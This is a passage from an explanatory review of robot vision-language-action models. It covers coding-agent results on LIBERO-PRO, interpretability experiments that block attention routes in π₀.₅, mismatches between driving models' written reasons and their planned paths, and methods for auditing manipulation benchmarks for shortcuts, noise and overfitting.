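Newer systems do much better on some of these tests. In October 2026, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, reported results for a coding agent, a general-purpose AI model that writes and runs programs. They gave the agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 5, access to the standard software that engineers use to read a robot's sensors and move its joints. It had no robot demonstrations and no practice on the tasks. On LIBERO-PRO it succeeded in 87.0% of 800 trials:

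| LIBERO-PRO suite and change | OpenVLA and π₀ | π₀.₅ | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, moved objects | 0% | 17% | 98% |
| Object, changed task | 0% | 1% | 97% |
| Spatial, moved objects | 0% | 20% | 98% |
| Spatial, changed task | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Goal, moved objects | 0% | 38% | 79% |
| Goal, changed task | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On the Long suite, the agent also scored 80% with moved objects and 65% with changed tasks. Chu and colleagues list no scores for the three VLAs on this suite.

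The agent succeeds after a move because it measures where the object is now. It identifies the object in a camera image and then writes a program that combines the object's pixels with a depth image. For a camera that points straight down,

X = (u − c) · Z / f

where u is the object's horizontal position in the image, c is the image centre, Z is the distance from the camera, f is the focal length in pixels and X is the sideways distance in metres. With f = 579, an object 100 pixels from the centre and 1.2 metres away is about 0.21 metres to the side. If somebody moves the object, the program computes a new X. The agent wrote programs for measurements of this kind in 96% of its LIBERO-PRO trials.

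The agent also checked whether its actions had worked. In one trial, the gripper missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. The agent detected this from the gap between the gripper's fingers and a new camera image, measured how the bottle was lying, and planned a different grasp. A policy that replays a familiar movement has no step for detecting a failed grasp and planning another.

The comparison with VLAs is not quite even, because the agent had depth images and exact camera calibration, whereas the VLAs worked from colour images. The simulator's clock also stopped while the agent computed its next action, and the agent could take hundreds of turns. On the Long suite, raising its limit from 100 to 200 turns increased success from 50% to 70%. An agent this slow could not catch a rolling ball. Chu and colleagues also have not tested it on a real robot, where depth images have noise and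 gaps.

The result also depends heavily on the underlying model. Success on the Long suite was 24.0% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, 72.5% with Opus 5 and 75.0% with Claude Fable 5.1. Household tasks require more than finding objects. On RoboCasa365, a larger set of kitchen tasks, the agent with Opus 5 succeeded 39.4% of the time.

Some of the agent's failures on LIBERO-PRO came from the success check. Chu and colleagues analysed 104 failed trials and attributed 42 to a criterion missing from the instruction and 17 to a check that contradicted the instruction. In their wider analysis, the agent failed 14 drawer trials after pulling the drawer out 62 to 136 mm, because the check required more than 140 mm. The agent had only the instruction to work from, whereas a VLA could have learned how far to pull from the demonstrations.

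### A learned policy that follows unfamiliar instructions

The coding agent avoids learned movements, but a learned policy can also improve on these tests. Physical Intelligence announced π₀.₇, a successor to π₀.₅, on 16 April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested it on tasks that contradict its training data. In the first test, the robot was told to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub, although robots in the recordings always did the opposite. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had recorded only the opposite direction. A robot relying on a scene shortcut would do the familiar task in both cases. π₀.₇ did significantly better than π₀.₅ and π₀.₆ on both tests.

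π₀.₇ is trained with more information about each recording than earlier models were. Besides the usual short description of the task, it gets a description of the current step, ratings of the demonstration's speed and quality, and in some cases a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. At run time, a separate image generator can draw this picture from the current camera images and the instruction, and redraws it at least every four seconds. The picture shows the goal described by the instruction, such as food inside the fridge. It was critical in the microwave test, which suggests that the policy still had difficulty following the words alone when they contradicted its training data.

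Varied data also mattered. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, success on short, unfamiliar tasks dropped substantially. Removing a random 20% reduced success much less. This fits Lian and colleagues' explanation, because when a scene appears with many tasks, the correct action depends more on the instruction.

π₀.₇ can also do some longer tasks for which the company recorded no robot demonstrations, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, if a person gives it one instruction at a time. The person's instructions supply the plan, so this is evidence that the robot can follow steps in a new combination, and not that it can work them out. The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

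Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. They warn that nobody can be sure which tasks are unfamiliar, because the dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear under another label. This doubt applies less to the reversed tasks than to the air fryer, because the reversed tasks require the robot to act against a pattern known to be in its data. The company ran all of these tests on its own robots and did not use LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-CF, so the results can't be compared directly with π₀.₅'s results on those benchmarks. In October 2026, the company opened a beta service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots, which should make it easier for outsiders to try moving the mug themselves.

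## Looking inside the model to see what moves the arm

When someone moves the mug and the arm still goes to the old place, the network may have failed to find the mug in the new image, or it may have found the mug while something else, such as a remembered position, controlled the arm. Both faults produce the same movement, so behavioural tests like LIBERO-PRO cannot distinguish them. A developer needs to know which fault occurred, because a network that can't find the mug needs more training or a separate detector, while one that can may only need a change in how the mug's location reaches the arm.

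Telling the two apart requires access to the network's internal activity. A VLA cuts each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a list of numbers, called a token, and updates these lists through a series of layers. Another set of tokens, the action tokens, becomes the movement. Researchers draw on three main kinds of internal evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

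| Evidence | Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Measure which image patches a word's token draws on | The network links the word to that part of the image | Whether the link affects the movement |
| Decoding | Train a small classifier to recover a fact from the internal numbers | The fact is still available inside the network | Whether the network uses it |
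| Blocking | Cut a connection and run the robot again | The connection affects the movement | Whether the uncut network works the same way |

### Attention and decoding

In each layer, a token i collects information from the others:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives it. The weights that each token gives add up to 1. If the token for "mug" puts 30% of its weight on the patches that show the mug, the network has connected the word with the right part of the image. But a large weight has little effect if vⱼ is small or if later layers discard the result. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found very different attention patterns that gave the same predictions in text classifiers. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy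 guide to what matters.

Decoding can show that a fact is still present in the network. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked robots for a different object in a familiar scene. In simulation, π₀.₅ went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. On a real arm, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the requested object from the network's internal activity almost perfectly.

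The network therefore still contained information about the request. But the classifier used the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, and that information can remain there even if the network never locates the object in the image. Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. They do not claim to have found the cause of the failures.

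### Six models and two shortcuts

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues combined attention measurements with blocking. They first tested six VLAs on five simulated LIBERO tasks in which an arm puts groceries in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object.

They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. π₀.₅ closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the requested object in 42.

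Both shortcuts lead to the old place in this test, so the researchers also kept the original scene and asked for a different object. They chose cases in which that object's current position, its training position and the position of the scene's usual target were all different:

| Model | Trials | Closed where the scene's usual target stood | Closed at the requested object's training place | Closed on the requested object |
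|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π₀-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π₀ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly took the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials separate the two shortcuts less clearly, because targets appear at only two positions in LIBERO's grocery tasks. The original object therefore often stood where the newly requested object had been during training.

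Zhang and colleagues then measured attention from the object's name to the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π₀.₅'s attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention on the object was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In π₀, attention on the object was 0.8 times the average even when the instruction named it.

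π₀ and π₀.₅ grew out of the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also follows moved objects. The difference between them was already there before either had trained on LIBERO, so it probably arose during their earlier robot training.

Even in π₀.₅, the name "BBQ sauce" did not draw clear attention to the right object, although the names of alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice did. Jiang and colleagues' BBQ sauce example may therefore not be typical of the model.

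### Blocking one route at a time

An instruction can reach π₀.₅'s action tokens by two routes. In the image route, image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

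If the network locates the moved object but doesn't use that location, blocking the image route should not change how often the arm reaches the object. If the network does use the location, blocking the image route should make the arm reach the object less often. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the object's old place, blocking the direct route should make the arm reach the object more often.

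The researchers counted reaches more strictly here. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had been during training, so a robot could reach it by recalling that location. They excluded those reaches, which reduced the starting figure to 29 of 200.

| π₀.₅ with moved objects, 200 trials each | Reaches | First closed at the old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
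| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both routes blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(With the direct route blocked, the robot completed more tasks than it made reaches because the strict count leaves out 40 reaches in the two excluded tasks.)

The image route was therefore already guiding the arm to the moved object in some trials, while the direct route pulled it back to the old place. Blocking both routes removed nearly all the extra reaches, so they depended on the image route. In a repeat with 250 trials per condition, the arm reached for the moved object 35 times with nothing blocked, 0 times with the image route blocked and 71 times with the direct route blocked.

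In the original scenes, π₀.₅ reached the object in all 200 trials when nothing was blocked and in 199 of 200 when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place when the object is where it was in training, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the conflict between them.

π₀ made no reaches by the strict count with either route blocked. This fits its weak attention to moved objects. π₀ and π₀.₅ thus both tend to return to the old place, but in π₀ the network doesn't seem to locate the object, while in π₀.₅ it often does and the direct route overrides it.

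Blocking the direct route more than doubled π₀.₅'s reaches, but its action tokens' attention to the moved object hardly changed. Attention alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of the effect of blocking.

To find out what information the direct route carries, the researchers gave π₀.₅'s two routes different instructions. In the orange juice task, the image tokens kept the orange juice instruction while the action tokens received the instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper first closed where that other object had been during training. It never did so when the action tokens received the orange juice instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct route can carry information about a remembered location, although the researchers mixed instructions in only two tasks.

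The direct route can also be useful. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already blocked it in π₀.₅ with objects in their usual places. The success rate stayed between 96.5% and 99% on three LIBERO suites but fell from 93.5% to 39% on the multi-step Long suite. In OpenVLA, blocking the action tokens' access to the text reduced success to zero on all four suites. A route's importance can therefore differ between models and between tasks.

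### Side effects of blocking

Networks are not trained with connections missing, so blocking connections may put a network in a state it would never enter in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many methods of altering internal activity produce unnatural states, some harmless and some misleading. An altered network can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, a problem that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to detect.

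The fall from 29 reaches to 0 could therefore partly reflect damage. But with the image route blocked, π₀.₅ still reached the object in 213 of 250 trials in the original scenes, so the block had not broken the model in general. Damage is even less likely to explain the rise to 64, since damage would rarely make an arm more accurate.

A harder problem is that the two routes are not fully separate. In π₀.₅, the instruction's tokens also draw on the image, so the direct route can carry visual information as well as remembered places. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, show this by copying internal activity from one run into another. They measured how far the copy shifted the planned path:

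E = (τ_copy − τ_original) · (τ_other − τ_original) / |τ_other − τ_original|²

Each τ is a planned path written as a list of positions, and τ_other is the path to the other object in the same scene. E is 0 if the copy has no effect in the direction of τ_other and 1 if it shifts the path all the way there.

Suppose the robot is told to pick up an apple on the left, and a banana lies on the right. Copying the early-layer activity for the word "banana" from another run can redirect the arm to the banana, even if the banana was on the left in that run. The word's token therefore encodes which object to take. In deeper layers, copying the activity of the text tokens transfers the target's location instead. In π₀.₅, image tokens also encode this location.

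The copying experiments covered only the first moment of each trial, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions. Swann and colleagues partly checked their findings on full tasks by letting π₀.₅'s action tokens draw on the rest of the network in only the three layers that had mattered most. On a real robot, this version succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original.

Copying activity piece by piece takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes estimate its effects from the network's gradients. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that these estimates closely matched the effects measured by actual copying in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 but not in π₀.₅.

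### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned their blocking test into a correction that works while the robot runs. π₀.₅ produces each short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step the network computes v, the direction of the adjustment. The correction computes v twice more, once with each route blocked, and takes the differences:

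v_image = v − v(image route blocked)

v_direct = v − v(direct route blocked)

v_corrected = v + a · v_image − b · v_direct

The first difference estimates what the image route contributes, and a sets how much to amplify it. The second estimates what the direct route contributes, and b sets how much of it to remove. The researchers used a = 5 and b = 1, which removes the direct contribution entirely. For the image route, they blocked only the main camera's access to the names of objects, and they did not correct the gripper's opening and closing.

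Take a moved object on the right, and count rightward movement as positive. Suppose v is −2, falls to −3 with the image route blocked, and rises to 1 with the direct route blocked. The image route then contributes 1 and the direct route −3, so

v_corrected = −2 + 5 × 1 − 1 × (−3) = 6

and the arm moves right. Fang and colleagues' earlier correction amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. If v would be 0 without any instruction, that effect is −2, and amplifying it by 1.5 gives −3, which sends the arm further left. This happened with the alphabet soup, where the earlier correction reduced π₀.₅'s reaches from 21 to 5 of 50.

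| π₀.₅ | No correction | Fang and colleagues' correction | Zhang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches, moved objects, Object suite | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Success, moved objects, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Success, moved objects, three suites | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Success, changed tasks, three suites | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| Success, original LIBERO tasks | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

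Success on moved objects in the Object suite rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. Evidently π₀.₅ could already pick up many of the objects it had been missing. The researchers chose a and b partly using trials that also count towards the table. On trials that shared no task or starting arrangement with those used to choose a and b, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

The gains varied greatly between objects. Reaches for the moved milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but those for the salad dressing, ketchup and BBQ sauce stayed at 0. On π₀, the same correction produced only 6 reaches in 500 trials and no successes, which is consistent with its image route having little useful information to amplify. Large moves also remained difficult. In another set of scenes with targets more than 30 cm from their training places, the correction raised π₀.₅'s reaches from 24% to 50%, while a push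 in the object's true direction raised them to 81%.

The correction also increases the time to compute each sequence of movements from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues blocked routes in only two models and ran all their trials with a simulated arm in LIBERO scenes, so nobody yet knows how common this conflict is in real kitchens.

### Written reasons in driving models

Decoding, blocking and measuring attention all require access to the network's internals, which a customer of a closed system doesn't have. Some driving VLAs write out a reason before they plan a path, which is easier to inspect, but that reason may not determine the path.

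In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this on three driving models. They used an image editor to erase objects that the models had named as reasons for their actions, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, from the camera images. Each model then produced a new reason and a new path.

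The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, so the text responded to the image, but the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

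They did count agreement in unedited scenes. They took every scene in which the model's reason mentioned going left or right, and checked on which side the planned path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

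The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This result may exaggerate the mismatch, because a car that moves slightly right within its lane on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its statements were about full turns, which are much easier to check this way.

AutoVLA's high agreement doesn't show that its reasons determine its path either. In another test, Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same and edited the text. They measured how far each edit moved the path, then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. Reversing or replacing the stated decision moved AutoVLA's path less than deleting the reason. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the path.

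Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its stated direction barely predicted where its path ended, but rewriting its decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, the largest such effect among the models. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so by this measure the text had about a fifth as much influence as the images.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path, even when the inserted reasons called for emergency braking or hard acceleration. The two results conflict on whether the text has any effect, but both suggest that it affects the path much less than the camera images do. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes some other designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not depend on the text.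 Editing the text in such a system would leave the path unchanged, even if the two normally agree.

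## How to audit a robot benchmark

Most people who compare robot policies can't examine the networks' internals, so they rely on benchmark scores. In March 2026 alone, at least 79 new papers reported results on LIBERO. That count comes from Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, who tested five simulated benchmarks instead of the policies that compete on them. Ideally, they write, researchers would train many policies on the same demonstrations and check whether a benchmark ranks them in the same order as a large set of real tasks does. But nobody has agreed on such a set, and retraining every policy would cost too much. Their audit asks four narrower questions:

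| Question | Procedure | What a bad result permits people to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Can a system without the ability score well? | Build a system that lacks the ability and test it | The score alone is not evidence of the ability |
| Is the gain larger than noise? | Compare two policies trial by trial | The gain alone is not evidence of progress |
| Does the score survive new samples from the training range? | Redraw the test scenes without leaving that range | Policies do better on the official scenes than on similar ones |
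| Did training data lie next to the test? | Train a small policy on data collected beside the test | The score alone is not evidence of generalisation |

Besides LIBERO, the audit covers CALVIN, in which an arm at a desk carries out chains of instructions, and RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. It also covers RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups. None of the audit's four questions concerns the success check, so a benchmark can do well and still miscount successes. Song and colleagues found faulty checks in RoboTwin 2.0.

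### Can a system without the ability score well?

A policy can get a high LIBERO score without understanding instructions, being large, or training on a lot of robot data, though people tend to read the score as evidence of all three. Jiang and colleagues built one with about 90 million parameters that combines DINOv2, a ready-made image network, with a small network that outputs movements. It never reads an instruction. LIBERO takes its instructions from a fixed public list, so the model can receive a code for each task instead.

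| Benchmark | Small model | A widely cited VLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, tasks completed out of 5 | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |
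| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The small model came within a percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four suites. It also beat OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, on all four.

The LIBERO scores are slightly inflated. The researchers trained a separate model for each suite, saved several versions during training and reported whichever did best on the test. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so other entrants could do the same. Without this selection, the final versions averaged 95.1% instead of 97.6%, still far above OpenVLA.

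On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, Lian and colleagues' model without instructions scored 9.8%, while this model, which received a task code, scored 98.8%. A policy therefore needs input that identifies the LIBERO task, but that input doesn't have to be language. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported signs of this. Replacing the task descriptions with labels such as "Task 5" made no statistically significant difference to how well a robot learned the Long suite.

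Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Passing is not evidence that someone can drive, but many who pass can. Likewise, the small model's score does not show that high-scoring VLAs lack general ability. Finding out whether they have it requires a different test, such as moving the mug.

They also conclude from the small model's low scores on RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv that these benchmarks do not have the same weakness. This is less convincing, because a small model can fail for many reasons. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller policy, with 49 million parameters, on the same number of RoboTwin 2.0 demonstrations (27,500). It succeeded in 73.4% of trials in varied scenes, and in 76.1% when they removed its language input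 without substituting a task code. A classifier trained alongside the version without language identified which of the 50 tasks it faced from the first camera image more than 99.9% of the time. A policy can therefore choose its task in RoboTwin 2.0 from the scene, even though the audit's small model did poorly on that benchmark.

The name RoboCasa covers more than one set of tasks, so a reader can't tell from the name alone how much a score depends on language. Lian and colleagues' model without instructions scored 44.6%, far above the 18.8% in the audit, but it was tested on tabletop tasks for a humanoid. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that these are distinct from the single-arm kitchen tasks.

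On SimplerEnv, the small model did read the instructions, because those in the standard training recordings don't come from a short fixed list. It still failed every trial, so its score shows that this model was inadequate but gives little evidence about which abilities a successful policy needs. A more direct check is to give a successful policy the wrong instructions. *MESA* (2026), a newer benchmark, did this with π₀.₅, and the policy's success rate dropped substantially.

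### Is the gain larger than noise?

Suppose an old policy succeeds in 80 of 100 trials and a new one in 86. If both policies face the same 100 starting scenes, an evaluator can compare them scene by scene. Scenes in which both succeed or both fail don't favour either policy, so the strength of the evidence for improvement depends on the scenes in which only one succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues use a paired test based on this idea. For a benchmark with several tasks and S trials per task, the formula is

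Z = L / √( S/(S − 1) × Σ (nₜ − dₜ²/S) ), summed over every task t

Here L is the new policy's total lead in successes, nₜ is the number of trials on task t in which only one policy succeeded, and dₜ is the new policy's lead on that task. The denominator estimates how much L would vary by chance. A Z above about 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the new policy were no better, a value that large would occur at most about 5% of the time.

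With one task and 100 trials, the scores of 80% and 86% are compatible with all of these results:

| Only the new policy succeeds | Only the old policy succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | Z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 80 | 14 | 2.51 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 76 | 10 | 1.62 | No, narrowly |
| 20 | 14 | 66 | 0 | 1.03 | No |

In the first row, L and nₜ are both 6, so Z = 6 / √(100/99 × (6 − 36/100)), or 2.51. In the last row the lead is still 6, but the policies disagree in 34 trials, so a lead of 6 could easily arise by chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two averages.

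Averages alone are sometimes enough to tell whether a gain is significant. Jiang and colleagues worked out the smallest and largest values of Z that each pair of averages allows. The gain cannot be significant if the largest value is below the significance threshold, and it must be significant if the smallest value is above it.

A LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 trials each. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 485 of the 500 trials, or 97%. By their formulas, a lead of one or two successes is never significant, and a lead of eight or more always is. A lead of three to seven may or may not be significant, so a new score between 97.6% and 98.4% is not enough to tell. Many LIBERO comparisons involve gaps of about this size. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six current models had averages between 96.5% and 98.1%.

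The lower limit is generous because the formula is an approximation that works best with many trials. If the two policies differ on only three trials and the new one succeeds on all three, the result is not significant at the 5% level in an exact test. Equally good policies would produce it one time in eight, as often as a coin lands heads three times in a row.

The researchers applied these limits to published claims of a new best score:

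| Benchmark | Claims that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Of the roughly 80% of LIBERO gains not shown to be significant, some cannot be significant, but others are undecided and might prove significant if the developers published the result of every trial. The shares of significant gains are higher for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer groups have reported results on these newer benchmarks, so the scores are further apart. The shares may be too high on every benchmark, because the researchers relied on each paper for the previous best score, and a paper that omits a strong rival will overstate its gain.

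Even a significant result applies only to the two trained policies tested. If the developers retrained the new policy from a different random start, it might lose its lead. Rerunning the same policy can change its score too. *StarVLA* (2026) reports enough variation on SimplerEnv that it runs the full evaluation five times and averages the results.

Some of this variation comes from the computer. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on ten LIBERO tasks on two machines with the same kind of graphics card but different processors. Tiny numerical differences appeared in the simulator in all ten tasks. In five tasks, the differences grew large enough to change the camera images and the robot's movements, and a few of these changes turned a success into a failure or the reverse. An evaluator who compares policies scene by scene should therefore run both on the same hardware.

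Matched scenes usually reduce the number of trials needed, because no policy gets easier scenes than another. Without them, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that an evaluator needs about 356 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Tests on real robots are often much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case with 20 trials per policy in which one policy led by 18 percentage points but still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse of the two.

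*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) is a good example of careful reporting. It runs each version of its system from the same starting states and counts the trials in which only one version succeeds. The full system beat the baseline by 28 percentage points. Some components added much less, and the paper does not treat those gains as strong evidence.

### Does the score survive new samples from the training range?

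LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus changed scenes in ways that LIBERO's training data did not cover, so a fall in score may mean only that the policy generalises poorly. An auditor who wants to know whether policies overfit the benchmark has to keep the changes within the range of the training data.

Suppose the training demonstrations place a mug anywhere within a 20 cm square, but the official test always places it in the centre. If the robot fails when the mug is outside the square, it has failed to generalize to a new position. But if it fails near a corner inside the square, which its training covered, the official score overstates how well it handles even familiar positions.

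A policy can become fitted to a benchmark's particular scenes without ever training on the test. Developers try many designs and settings, keep those with the best test scores, and build on other groups' published successes. Over the years, this favours methods that suit those scenes. Jiang and colleagues call this process creeping overfitting.

They found a large effect on CALVIN. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) describes four versions of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch and three coloured blocks. In the most common version of the test, a policy is trained on three desks and tested on the fourth. It receives 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it, and gets the next instruction only after completing the current one. Its score is the average number of tasks completed per chain.

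During training, the blocks start at varied positions, but the official test uses the same few positions throughout. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else:

| Policy | Official positions | Redrawn positions | Fall | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 21% |

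The share of chains that X-VLA completed in full dropped from 70.9% to 45.9%. These drops are far too large to be noise. The researchers point out that later policies fell further, which might suggest that overfitting has grown over time. But all three policies lost between a fifth and a quarter of their score, so the later ones may have fallen further mainly because they started higher.

Other redraws made little difference. New chains of instructions changed the CALVIN scores by at most 0.11 tasks. On LIBERO, the researchers generated new starting scenes with the benchmark's own program and ran each of three policies 10,000 times. Success rates changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, all within the range expected by chance. Evidently, the policies had not just memorised LIBERO's test scenes. This is consistent with the very low scores on LIBERO-PRO, because new scenes from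 the same program vary only within that program's limits.

In LIBERO's Object suite, the official test scenes vary less than the task files allow. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared scenes and files in all four suites and found this mismatch only in Object. Each Object task file allows the target to start anywhere in a 5 cm square. In the test scenes, six of the ten targets have a fixed starting point, and the starting points of the other four vary by less than 2 cm.

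To see whether this matters, they programmed an arm to look up the target's usual position and go there, without using a camera or reading the instruction. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the official scenes, but in only 10 when they redrew the target's position from the full square. When they compared matched trials, the arm succeeded only with the official scene in 17 pairs and only with the redrawn scene in 2. If the redraw made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0007 by an exact paired test.

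The redrawn scenes could also have been harder in some other way. Allada and colleagues checked this by giving the same arm the target's true position, and it then succeeded in all 30 redrawn scenes. So the arm could reach the new positions, and it had failed earlier because it was going to the wrong place. The experiment covered one task and does not show that any trained policy relies on a remembered point.

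A similar control would help interpret the CALVIN result. A block near the edge of its range may be harder to grip than one at an official position, even for a policy that was never fitted to the test. Jiang and colleagues treat any drop within the training range as overfitting, but some of the drop could come from harder positions. Either way, the official score overstates performance across the training range.

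On SimplerEnv, they changed a task in which the robot stacks a green cube on a yellow one. They asked for the reverse order, or started the cubes on top of other blocks, or redrew the positions of the cubes and the arm:

| Policy | Official task | Reverse order | Cubes start on blocks | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 31.3% | 55.6% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 47.6% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
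| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| CogACT | 20.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 10.8% |

The two better policies handled the reverse order but did much worse when the cubes started on blocks. SimplerEnv uses a single fixed camera, so a raised cube can look like one farther away on the table. The policies may have estimated each cube's distance from its height in the image, as MonoDepth did with cars, which works only if the cube rests on the table. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

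It is also less clear here that the changes stay inside the training range. The researchers searched the descriptions of 53,192 training demonstrations and found 41 for green on yellow and 30 for the reverse, which is good evidence for the colour change. For the raised cubes, they rely partly on how often words such as "tower" appear, which does not show how often the robot practised picking up a cube at that height.

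### Did training data lie next to the test?

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SimplerEnv as a way to test policies without a real robot. Developers usually train a policy on recordings of a real arm, then test it in simulation. The two differ greatly, so a high score for a policy trained this way may be evidence that it can generalise. However, SimplerEnv does not restrict training data, so a developer can avoid this difference by training on data collected in the simulator.

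Jiang and colleagues tried an extreme version of this. The test has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting scenes. For each task, a program recorded 120 successful demonstrations in the simulator, five around each starting scene, with the objects shifted by up to about 2.5 mm in each direction and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate policy for each task, each with only 22 million parameters, using no other robot data.

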